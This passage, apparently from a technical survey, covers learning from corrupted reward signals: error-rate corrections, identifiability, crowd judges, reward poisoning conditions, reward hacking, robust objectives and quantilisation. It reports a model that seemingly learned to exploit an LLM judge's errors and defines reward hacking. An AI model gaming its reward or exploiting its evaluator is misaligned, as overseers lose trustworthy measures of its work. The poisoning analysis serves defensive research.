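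In a control test, the prompt stated what had happened. When nothing had changed, all three models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so they could understand the question. Adding a matching record should not have made the answers worse, but Llama then called the honest scorekeeper a liar 29% of the time. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model could not answer reliably even when the prompt contained the answer, so Nik Khah disregarded its other results.

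The models also had to pick which of two new buttons paid, in a separate prompt with the same history. If the scorekeeper is lying, the right choice is the button it reports as paying nothing. Even when the Qwen models had correctly identified the liar, they chose that button only 12% to 20% of the time. Llama did so 37% to 44% of the time.

Some of the results are weaker than they appear in the table. Before the main test, Nik Khah set rules for discarding results, including a minimum accuracy of 90% when the prompt stated the answer, but did not specify whether the rules applied to a model's overall score or to each situation separately. If they applied to each situation, both of Llama's results for honest scorekeepers fail, as does the 72B model's result for swapped payouts. The 72B model's 38% error rate when nothing had changed and all of the 32B model's results still pass.

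Nik Khah draws no conclusion about the effect of model size from three models. These were open-weight models from 2024 that had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current frontier models.

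## Assumptions about how the signal errs

One verified record was enough to show whether Nik Khah's scorekeeper was lying. Most faulty signals are less predictable, and a learner may have no trusted record to check them against. The learner can still recover some information about the true reward if its designers know what kind of errors the signal makes.

### Known error rates

Suppose a camera program judges whether the robot has cleaned the kitchen properly after each attempt. The program makes random errors. It passes 20% of failed attempts (false positives) and fails 10% of successful ones (false negatives). If the robot really succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the program passes a fraction

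0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

A pass rate of 55% therefore means that the robot succeeds half the time.

Wang, Liu and Li extended this correction to any finite number of reward levels in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020). Their *confusion matrix* C gives the probability of observing each reward level for each true one. If R lists the reward levels and C has an inverse, the learner replaces each observed reward with the matching entry of C⁻¹R. In the kitchen, a pass then counts as 8/7 and a fail as −2/7. A successful attempt receives 0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1 on average, and a failed one receives 0.2 × 8/7 − 0.8 × 2/7 = 0. The corrected rewards therefore match the true rewards on average. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, converges to the optimal values when it uses these corrected rewards.

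The correction makes individual rewards more variable, so the learner needs more data. The number of samples grows by a factor of at most about 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of the matrix. With two reward levels, det(C) is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. For the camera program, this bound is 1/0.7², or about 2. For a program that passed 50% of failures and failed 40% of successes, it would be 100. If the rates add up to exactly 1, the program passes successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the robot's work.

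Wang and colleagues note that this does not contradict the No Free Lunch theorem, because they assume a particular kind of random error. They also focus on error rates that are the same in every state. The shower sensor breaks this assumption. If the robot applied the kitchen correction in the shower, it would count every step there as 8/7, the highest possible corrected reward.

### The mirror solution

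Now suppose nobody knows the program's error rates. If it passes a fraction a of failures and fails a fraction b of successes, its pass rate is a + (1 − a − b)p, where p is the robot's true success rate. A pass rate of 55% could come from a robot that never succeeds, if the program passes 55% of failures, or from one that always succeeds, if the program fails 45% of successes.

Watching the robot try different policies would rule out many combinations of error rates, but one alternative always survives.

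| | Original | Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that pass | 20% | 90% |
| Successes that pass | 90% | 20% |
| True success rate | p | 1 − p |
| Pass rate | 0.2 + 0.7p | 0.2 + 0.7p |

The mirror world swaps good and bad outcomes and changes the signal to compensate, as in the proof of the No Free Lunch theorem. In that world, a robot gets worse at its job as its pass rate rises.

Assuming that the two error rates add up to less than 1 is enough to exclude the mirror. They add up to 0.3 in the original and to 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 in the mirror. If a solution's rates add up to x, its mirror's add up to 2 − x, so unless x is exactly 1, the assumption removes one of the two. Economists, who face the same problem with wrong answers in surveys, call this the monotonicity condition. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) attributes it to *Misclassification of the dependent variable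 in a discrete-response setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998). According to *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018), it holds when people's reports contain more information about the truth than random reports would.

With this assumption, the learner can rank policies by their true success rates, because a higher pass rate always means more successes. It still doesn't know how much better one policy is than another, because every observed difference is 1 − a − b times the true one. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014) credits this result to Hausman and colleagues. If a new cleaning method raises the pass rate by 7 percentage points, it raises the true success rate by at least 7, and by 10 if the error rates are 0.2 and 0.1. The learner doesn't need the size of the true difference to choose the method with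 the most successes, but it does need it to decide whether the new method is worth the extra electricity.

Even the ranking can be wrong if a policy affects how many rewards the learner receives. Wang and colleagues tested their correction on CartPole, a simulated task in which the learner balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. They changed some of these rewards to −1. When 70% are changed, the observed reward averages −0.4 per step, so the learner maximizes its total observed reward by dropping the pole as soon as possible. At that noise rate, one standard algorithm scored 17 with the noisy rewards and 186 with rewards corrected using the known error rates.

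It scored 189 when it had to estimate the error rates itself. The estimation method requires that an action in a given state always earns the same true reward. The learner collects many readings for each action and state, takes the most common one as the truth, and counts how often the others appear. With two reward levels, this works only if each error rate is below one half, which is a stronger condition than monotonicity. If the camera program passed 60% of failures and failed 10% of successes, the most common reading for a failure would be "success".

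If the true reward is random, repeating the measurement does not help. A robot that succeeds 55% of the time and is judged by a perfect program produces the same readings as a robot that succeeds 50% of the time and is judged by the faulty program.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) presents a method that also learns the errors during training and can handle continuous rewards. It trains a network to predict the distribution of observed rewards in each situation, then moves each observed reward into the range with the highest predicted probability. The paper's methods scored best, or within 5% of the best, in 44 of 48 simulated settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. But they also assume that the correct range is the one observed most often.

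### Knowing which questions are biased

A mirror solution can be easy to miss. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies a learner that asks people to compare answers, where the comparisons are biased on a fraction α of the questions. It describes two possible worlds that differ in which answers are better on the biased questions. People pick the better answer to a biased question with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second.

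Gaikwad states that a "calibration oracle", which tells the learner which questions are biased, is enough to solve the problem. The learner asks only about flagged questions and decides by majority vote which world it is in. According to the paper, it needs at most

(1/(2αε²)) log(γ/η)

comparisons, where γ is the loss from acting on the wrong world and η is the loss one will accept. With 5% of questions biased, ε = 0.1 and an acceptable loss of a tenth of γ, that is about 2,300 comparisons.

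This cannot be right for the example in the paper, where each question has two answers and the second world reverses which one is better on every biased question. Take ε = 0.1 and a biased question for which A is the better answer in the first world:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | A | B |
| Chance that people pick the better answer | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that people pick A | 60% | 60% |

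The reward and the bias flip together, so people pick A equally often in both worlds. The proof assumes the recorded votes average ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. That is true of votes for the better answer, but the learner doesn't know which answer is better. The oracle doesn't help, because it reveals which questions are biased but not the direction of the bias.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the loss without an oracle, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the learner collects more comparisons. The bound is correct but loose for this example. The learner behaves the same way in both worlds, and its losses add up to at least γ, so it loses at least γ/2 in one of them however many comparisons it collects.

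With three or more answers to a question, the worlds might agree about some pairs, and comparing those pairs would distinguish the worlds. The majority vote would also work if people picked the better answer 60% of the time in both worlds, since they would then pick A 60% of the time in one and 40% in the other. But this assumption is the monotonicity condition again, and it removes the bias that is the paper's subject. A few flagged questions with known answers would be more useful than the flags alone.

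### Three independent judges

The error rates of several judges can be estimated from their answers if they err independently. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse for combining labels from many people. The model gives each judge their own confusion matrix. It also assumes that, given the true label, one judge's answer carries no information about another's, so any tendency to agree must come from the true label.

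For example, suppose three people each watch a recording of the robot's work, with the same error rates as the camera program, and the robot succeeds half the time. Each person passes 55% of the attempts. If their verdicts were unrelated, two of them would both pass an attempt 0.55² = 30.25% of the time, but in fact they do so 42.5% of the time. The excess of 12.25 percentage points equals

p(1 − p)(1 − a − b)².

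A third judge makes it possible to separate the success rate from the error rates. With only two judges, different combinations of these rates give the same excess.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 12.1% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 16.4% |
| One judge passes an attempt | 55% | 55% |
| Two judges both pass it | 42.5% | 42.5% |
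| All three judges pass it | 36.9% | 35.1% |

Dawid and Skene gave an algorithm but did not prove that the data determine a unique answer. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), later researchers proved this by treating the judges' joint answers as a table with one dimension per judge, which under certain conditions can be decomposed in only one way. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) proved a related result in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*. When error rates vary from item to item, three independent noisy labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify those rates.

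The labels can still be swapped. *InstanT* (2023) states the underlying theorem as holding "up to label permutation". If all three people pass 90% of failures and 20% of successes, and the robot succeeds half the time, then every number in the first explanation's last three rows stays the same. Adding more judges would not change this. But knowing that one judge does better than chance is now enough to rule out the swap. The other judges do better than chance if they tend to agree with that judge, and worse if they tend to disagree.

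Independence is harder to justify. Language-model judges, for example, share errors. Researchers have added the difficulty of each item to the model, but according to the 2021 paper, it is unclear whether these richer models are identifiable. A bias that the judges share is a worse problem. If all three pass the kitchen whenever it smells of lemon, the method will identify the smell as the hidden property, because it explains their agreement perfectly.

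### Random errors in training language models

The automatic checkers that developers use to train language models also make both kinds of error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how much random error such training can tolerate without correction. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small language model, on 374 short programming problems, using the fraction of tests that each program passed as the reward. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote a group of programs, and with some probability the researchers reversed every test result for the whole group.

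After training without errors, the model scored 0.890 on 90 other problems with correct tests. Its average score stayed within 1 percentage point of this at every error rate up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. The experiment is too small to show that errors are harmless, since the 95% interval for the effect of a 20% error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

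The formula for the pass rate helps to explain this tolerance. The training algorithm compares each program with the average of its group, so reversing all the results turns every "better than average" into an equally strong "worse than average". If this happens with probability p, the average push on the model is 1 − 2p times the correct one. This is 1 − a − b with both error rates equal to p. At 20% noise, the push is 60% as strong but still points the right way. (The algorithm also limits the size of each update, so the match is not exact.)

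The same error rate can lower the score more when errors affect individual results than when they affect whole groups, because individual errors mix up the comparisons within a group. At 10% noise, the model's best score was 0.891 when whole groups flipped and 0.854 when individual test results did, though the second figure comes from only two runs.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so the model could not learn to exploit them. They say their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots, the kind of systematic error that did the most damage in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. Plesner and colleagues did try replacing the tests with a language model that predicted the results. With a larger model as the judge, the best score was 0.871. With a smaller one, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's ratings rose. This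 would be expected if the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors, but each judge had only one run, and the researchers do not claim to have found the cause.

Researchers disagree about how much reward errors matter in mathematics. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Qwen models improved even with incorrect reward signals, and a 2026 reply arguing that noise does harm performance.

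### Experts who make random mistakes

Demonstrations can contain random errors too. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who follows a good policy π* but at each step, with probability η, takes an action from some noise distribution ν instead. The learner sees only the mixture,

π_η = (1 − η)π* + ην,

and wants to do as well as the expert would without the mistakes.

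The learner can subtract the noise and recover π* if it knows η and ν, but not if it knows neither. For example, an owner who heads for the kitchen 80% of the time may always mean to go there and be distracted 20% of the time, may always mean to go to the bathroom and be distracted 80% of the time, or may make no mistakes and like variety.

Sriraman and colleagues restore identifiability with three assumptions:

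- the expert always means to take the same action in a given state;
- when the expert makes a mistake, no single action has a probability above ρ;
- η(1 + ρ) is less than 1.

The expert's intended action then appears with probability at least 1 − η, and any other action with probability at most ηρ. The third assumption is that 1 − η > ηρ, which makes the intended action the most common one. The expert must make mistakes less than half the time if they may all go to the same wrong action (ρ = 1), but can make them up to 99% of the time if no wrong action gets more than 1% of the mistakes (ρ = 0.01).

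Identifying the expert's policy from finished demonstrations can still take an impractical amount of data. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows like (1/(1 − η))^H for a task of H steps, even if the learner knows the noise exactly. If mistakes occur at 20% of steps (η = 0.2), only about one in five billion demonstrations of a 100-step task contains no mistakes. After an early mistake, the rest of the demonstration may take place in states that a flawless expert would never visit.

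The learner can avoid this by acting on its own and asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Under the three assumptions, the number of attempts it then needs does not depend on the length of the task.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small model that learned to add 31 numbers and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 7. The teacher had a 20% chance of going wrong at each step, and once it went wrong, it stayed wrong. Models that always took their own most likely step and learned from the teacher's response reached perfect accuracy. Models that imitated finished solutions or used the standard interactive methods had learned nothing after more than a million interactions with the teacher.

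### Distortions that preserve order

Some signals are wrong in a consistent way. The owner might rate rooms on a personal scale that exaggerates small faults and barely distinguishes between serious ones. Suppose the observed reward is the same increasing function of the true reward in every state, but the learner doesn't know the function. The learner can then rank the states by true reward but learns nothing about how large the differences between them are.

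| | Worst state | Middle state | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| True reward, first possibility | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| True reward, second possibility | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Suppose one action leads to the middle state for certain, while another leads to the worst or the best state with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better than the middle state if that state is worth 0.2 and worse if it is worth 0.8. Knowing how the states rank is enough if the robot can reliably reach any state and will work for so long that the rewards along the way don't matter, since it can go to the best state and stay there. Otherwise it also needs to know how much better one state is than another, which the owner's choices between such gambles would reveal.

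If the distortion is a straight line with a positive slope, it preserves the trade-offs between rewards. Chen and colleagues describe this as one of the few cases where errors leave the optimal policy unchanged. At the other extreme, if each state can have its own increasing distortion, the readings do not even show which states have higher true rewards. A kitchen with a true reward of 0.2 might read 0.8, while a bathroom with a true reward of 0.9 reads 0.3.

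### Small errors

A different assumption limits the size of the errors. If every reading is within ε of the true reward, the learner cannot know the true reward exactly, but it can safely maximise the observed one. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best for the observed reward. Over t steps, the two kinds of return differ by at most εt for any policy, so

true return of π* ≤ observed return of π* + εt ≤ observed return of π̂ + εt ≤ true return of π̂ + 2εt.

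The learner's regret is therefore at most 2ε per step, and it can be that large. If the signal is 0.5 in both rooms and ε is 0.1, the true reward might be 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other, so a learner that chooses the worse room loses 0.2 per step.

The guarantee doesn't help with the large errors that led Everitt and colleagues to reject this assumption. No policy can lose more than 1 per step, so the guarantee is uninformative once ε reaches 0.5. In the shower example, the error is 1, and the guarantee allows a regret of 2 per step.

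A small average error is not enough, because one badly wrong state can ruin the result, as at the railway junction.

### A limited total of corruption

Errors can also be large but infrequent. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner that repeats a task over many episodes. The environment behaves normally in most episodes, but an adversary controls the rewards and the results of actions in the other C. The learner does not know C or which episodes are corrupt. Examples of such corruption include click fraud in online advertising and patients in a clinical trial who don't follow their prescriptions.

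Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a regret of about

√T + C

over T episodes, if we leave out constants and logarithms. Here C adds up the amount of corruption in each episode, and again the learner does not need to know it. Their method runs several algorithms side by side, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and compares their results to find out which assumptions fail. If corruption totals 10,000 over a million episodes, each worth at most 1, the formula gives a regret of 11,000, or about 1% of the maximum. The earlier bound of Lykouris and colleagues, roughly (1 + C)√T + C², exceeds the maximum in this case and so guarantees nothing.

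Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proved a similar guarantee for comparisons, where an adversary sees each person's answer and can reverse up to C of them. The regret again grows in proportion to C, but this learner must be given an upper limit on C. It evaluates a policy by its average return in the worst fraction α of cases. When α falls from 1 to 0.1, the part of the bound due to ordinary noise grows about threefold, while the part due to corruption grows tenfold because the adversary can concentrate on the few cases included in that average.

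None of these guarantees protects the robot in the shower. Wei and colleagues measure the corruption in an episode by the largest error anywhere in the environment, whether or not the learner goes there. A sensor that is always wrong by 1 in one room therefore adds 1 to C in every episode. After T episodes C equals T, which is already the largest possible regret, so the guarantee is worthless. A permanent error of 0.01 adds only 0.01T, so the guarantee still has some value, but the assumption of small errors would give much the same result.

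An attacker can exploit the fact that the learner does not go everywhere. Suppose the kitchen is worth 0.8 and the bathroom 0.3, and the attacker wants the robot in the bathroom. Whenever the robot enters the kitchen, the attacker changes the reading to 0.1. The robot soon prefers the bathroom, where the reading is correct, and visits the kitchen only occasionally to check. The attacker rarely has to change anything, yet the robot's regret grows by 0.5 per step. This doesn't contradict the guarantee of Wei and colleagues, because their C includes the change the attacker would make to the kitchen reading in every episode, even when the robot stays away.

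Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, worked out when such cheap attacks are possible in *linear MDPs*, in which rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on known features. The attacker pays for each change to a reward that the learner receives, and wants it to follow a target policy in nearly every episode. Their test looks for false reward weights that

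- leave the reward for every target action unchanged,
- make each target action better in the long run than any alternative, by a margin of at least ε, in every state that the target policy visits, and
- stay within the size limit for reward weights.

If the largest possible ε is positive, the attack works against any learner whose average regret would otherwise tend to zero, and the average corruption per episode becomes negligible. This is because the attacker corrupts rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, which it does less and less often. If the largest ε is zero or negative, a successful attack on at least one standard algorithm requires total corruption that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

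The attack in the flat works because each room has its own reward, so the attacker can falsify one without changing the other. Suppose instead that the robot chooses between cleaning one room or two, and knows that its reward is proportional to the number of rooms it cleans. An attacker who wants it to clean only one has to leave the reward for one room unchanged. The reward for two rooms must then be twice as large, so no false weights can make cleaning one room look better.

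## Acting well when the true reward stays undetermined

A learner often has to act while several reward functions still fit its data and its designers' assumptions. If these functions differ only by a constant or by potential shaping, it can maximise any of them. The choice is harder when maximising them requires different behaviour, as when the bathroom might be either the best room or the worst.

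Many methods pick one reward function that fits and plan with it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call these "best-case" methods, because they work well if the pick happens to be right.

### Maximising the wrong reward function

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a learner can safely maximise a substitute for the true reward, which they call a proxy. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies π and π′ in opposite orders:

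J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. Otherwise they are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may give two policies the same return when the true returns differ, but it never reverses their order.

In one example from "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking", a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true return 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true return 2).

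Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can clean each room with any probability. If it cleans the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, the proxy return rises by 0.1 and the true return falls by 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Suppose a set of policies contains an *open set*, which roughly means some policy together with every small adjustment to its probabilities. Any two reward functions that are unhackable on that set rank all its policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless the two sums always rise and fall together, some small change in these frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and an open set contains policies that differ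 by such a change.

The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies whose proxy return is within some fixed distance of the best. Excluding policies with low proxy return therefore doesn't help, and a learner that picks the wrong reward function can generally increase it while lowering the true reward.

One objection to the definition is that it doesn't account for which policies training can reach. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is "arguably too strict". It counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which a learner is unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. Cross and colleagues similarly concede that their result shows that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that they are likely.

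The definition also does not account for how much true reward is lost. A proxy within 0.01 of the true reward in every state is usually hackable, but maximising it loses at most 0.02 of true reward per step.

The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows that if at least two of them behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without making them all equal. A designer can find one by gradually changing the true reward function until two policies tie, and stopping before they swap places. But this requires knowing the true reward function, and the proxy may leave out very little of its ranking. In a world with two states and two actions, for example, if a reward function ranks all four deterministic policies strictly, a designer can make only one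 pair tie without making all four equal.

### Four rules and three rooms

A learner that doesn't commit to one reward function can maximise the average reward across the candidate functions, maximise the worst-case reward among them, or optimise less hard. These rules can lead to different choices.

Suppose a robot's sensor reads 1 in the bathroom, 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.5 in the hall. The hall reading is certainly correct. At most one of the other two readings is wrong, and if one is, the true reward in that room is 0. This leaves three possible reward functions. The designers give an 80% probability to the one that matches every reading and 10% to each of the others.

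| Rule | Where the robot spends its time | All readings correct | Bathroom wrong | Kitchen wrong | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Bathroom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Highest worst-case reward | Hall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | Bathroom 20%, hall 80% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.4 |
| Random choice among readings of at least 0.8 | Bathroom or kitchen | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

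The middle columns show the expected reward per step. The best choice for the worst case depends on whether the robot wants to secure a high reward or to avoid falling far short of what it could have had. The random choice isn't the best by any of these measures, but compared with staying in the bathroom, it loses only 0.09 of average reward and raises the worst-case reward from 0 to 0.4. It also doesn't use the designers' probabilities.

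### The average over the identified set

Averaging is the easiest rule to compute. Because returns are sums of rewards, a policy's average return over the set equals its return under the average reward function, so the robot can plan as if the rooms were worth 0.9, 0.72 and 0.5.

The probabilities are hard to choose. Lazzati and Metelli show that even treating all reward functions between fixed limits as equally likely favours some behaviour over others. Suppose the owner of the two-room flat gets a separate reward for staying or moving in each room, and we draw all four rewards at random from the same range. If the owner is very patient, settling in the kitchen and settling in the bathroom are each the best policy about 35% of the time, and walking back and forth is best about 29% of the time. Staying in whichever room the owner is already in is almost never best, because the two rooms would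 have to be almost equally good.

Lazzati and Metelli instead choose limits that give every policy an equal share of the possible reward functions. They derive a formula for the average of the reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and the learner uses this average to plan in its new environment. Giving equal shares removes the bias they identified, but it is still an assumption about people, because it treats an owner who paces between two rooms forever as just as likely as one who settles down.

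### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

A worst-case rule needs limits on the reward functions, though it doesn't need probabilities. Multiplying a reward function by a million usually leaves it compatible with a flawless demonstrator's behaviour and makes the regret a million times larger, so without limits the worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy. Lazzati and Metelli write that the bias introduced by a particular choice of limits is unclear, and that the resulting policy can be too cautious and hard to compute.

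Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that language models should guard against regret instead of low reward. They assume that the learned rewards for the possible responses to a prompt may be wrong by a total of b. If response i has learned reward r̂ᵢ and the model chooses it with probability πᵢ, the two rules are:

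- for reward, maximise Σπᵢr̂ᵢ − b × (the largest πᵢ);
- for regret, maximise Σπᵢr̂ᵢ − (the largest value of r̂ᵢ − bπᵢ).

Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and b is 1. The first rule gives the top two responses 50% each, and the second gives them 60% and 40%. Both rules hedge, but the first rule's penalty doesn't depend on which response ranks higher. Wang and colleagues proved that if the learned rewards rank the responses correctly, the second rule earns at least as much true reward as the first.

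Wang and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on a learned reward and measured its improvement with a separate reward model. The improvement peaked at 1.43 with the regret rule and 0.79 with the worst-case reward rule. GRPO, a standard training method without either safeguard, reached 1.27. A simpler version of the regret rule reached only 1.17, so the benefit depends on which version is used. The separate model was a substitute for human judgment. They also used a stronger reward model of this kind to set the size of b, which developers could not do without a more trustworthy evaluator.

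Minimising worst-case regret often means randomising. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows this for the choice of whether to treat a patient. The rule that minimises worst-case regret is deterministic when the data determine which option is better and randomises when they don't.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Another way to limit the set is to assume that the proxy is reliable for behaviour people have already seen. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy and assume that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations this policy visits. They then find the policy with the highest reward under the worst reward function that fits. Its improvement on the reference policy is at least

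r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Here m is how much the new policy raises the average proxy reward, and χ² measures how differently it distributes its time compared with the reference policy. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy.

For example, suppose the reference policy visits four rooms equally often, the proxy is +1 in two of them and −1 in the other two, and r is 0.8. A robot that divides its time between the two good rooms has m = 1 and χ² = 1, so it is certain to improve the true reward by 0.8. A robot that stays in one of them has the same m, but χ² is 3, and the guarantee drops to 0.8 − 0.6 × √2, or about −0.05. The guarantee is lower because a proxy error in that room has a larger effect when the robot spends all its time there.

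The formula applies only to policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be. In simulated tasks such as traffic control and pandemic policy, this approach had better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that relied on a single proxy and penalised departures from the reference policy. But Liu and colleagues excluded runs in which a policy reached situations the reference policy doesn't visit from its worst-case score, and reported separately how often this happened. They also say that nobody has a principled way to choose r.

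Other guarantees for pessimistic learning have similar conditions. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) shows that a language model can match any policy in a certain class if the training data cover that policy well and the candidate reward functions include the true one. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models and uses the lowest of their reward estimates for each response. This helps where the estimates differ, but not where they all have the same error.

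### Quantilisation

The third response is to optimise less hard. Everitt and colleagues adapted Jessica Taylor's idea of *quantilisation*. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

The analysis uses the assumptions of Theorem 16, under which both the RL agent and the CR agent can lose almost everything. At most q states are corrupt, and at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

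At least (1 − δ)|S| of the |S| states are therefore worth δ or more. In the worst case, q corrupt states with a true reward of 0 are also in the draw. Everitt and colleagues bound the chance of picking one by q/((1 − δ)|S|), so the agent's expected reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).

A higher δ makes the sound states in the draw better, but it also leaves fewer of them, so a corrupt state becomes a likelier pick. The best compromise is where the derivative is zero, at (1 − δ)² = q/|S|, which means

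δ = 1 − √(q/|S|).

Both factors in the expected reward are then equal to 1 − √(q/|S|). No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, δ is about 0.97 and the regret, averaged over the random draw, is at most 0.06. The agent has up to a 3% chance of picking a corrupt state, and if it does, it stays there permanently.

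A corrupt sensor might also give a good state a low reading. This doesn't break the bound, because a sensor that does this can't also give a bad state a high reading. The theorem does have a small gap, because Everitt and colleagues assume only that good states are common among the risky ones. If many safe states have low rewards, |S| in the formula should be the number of risky states.

The bound is weak when there are few states. For the ten-room house with two faulty sensors, it allows a regret of 0.69. In the world where rooms 1 and 10 had swapped rewards, the agent does better. With δ = 0.55, it picks one of rooms 6 to 10, whose true rewards average 0.62, so its regret is 0.38, compared with 0.9 for the agent that settled in room 10.

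Randomising helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximiser prefers, like the shower. It would gain nothing if corruption affected states at random.

### The wrong kind of randomness

Many learning algorithms already act at random some of the time, but *ε-greedy* and *softmax* learners don't give the same protection. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one in a fraction ε of steps. A softmax learner follows the Boltzmann rule, so it takes better-looking actions more often.

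In a version of Everitt and colleagues' counterexample, a robot has 100 actions. One leads to the kitchen, where the true and observed rewards are both 0.9. The other 99 lead to the shower, where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Because those 99 actions have a higher observed reward, a softmax robot goes to the kitchen less than 1% of the time, and an ε-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 goes there 0.1% of the time. Both have regret close to 0.9. A quantilising robot has an expected regret of 0.45 because it chooses between the two rooms rather than among the 100 actions.

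For the same reason, choosing at random among high-scoring policies may not help, because they could all lead to the same corrupt state. In environments where an agent can't stay in one place, Everitt and colleagues' general version chooses among policies that get their reward from separate groups of states. An agent that spends much of its time travelling gets little reward from any one state, so the guarantee is often weak. The agent must also estimate the value of every possible policy, which makes this version impractical.

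Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler idea on a small grid. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The first learner uses Q-learning with ε = 0.1.

| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
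| ε-greedy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The ε-greedy learner's observed reward was about 0.92 in every case, which gave no sign of a problem. The quantilising agents had similar observed rewards and usually much higher true rewards, although their results varied widely between runs.

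An agent that chose evenly among the corrupt tile and the goals would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these averages, but the results for one goal are lower, especially at the higher thresholds. Everitt and colleagues do not explain the difference. Good states were much rarer on this grid than the theorem assumes, so the experiment doesn't test the bound.

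### How much to hold back

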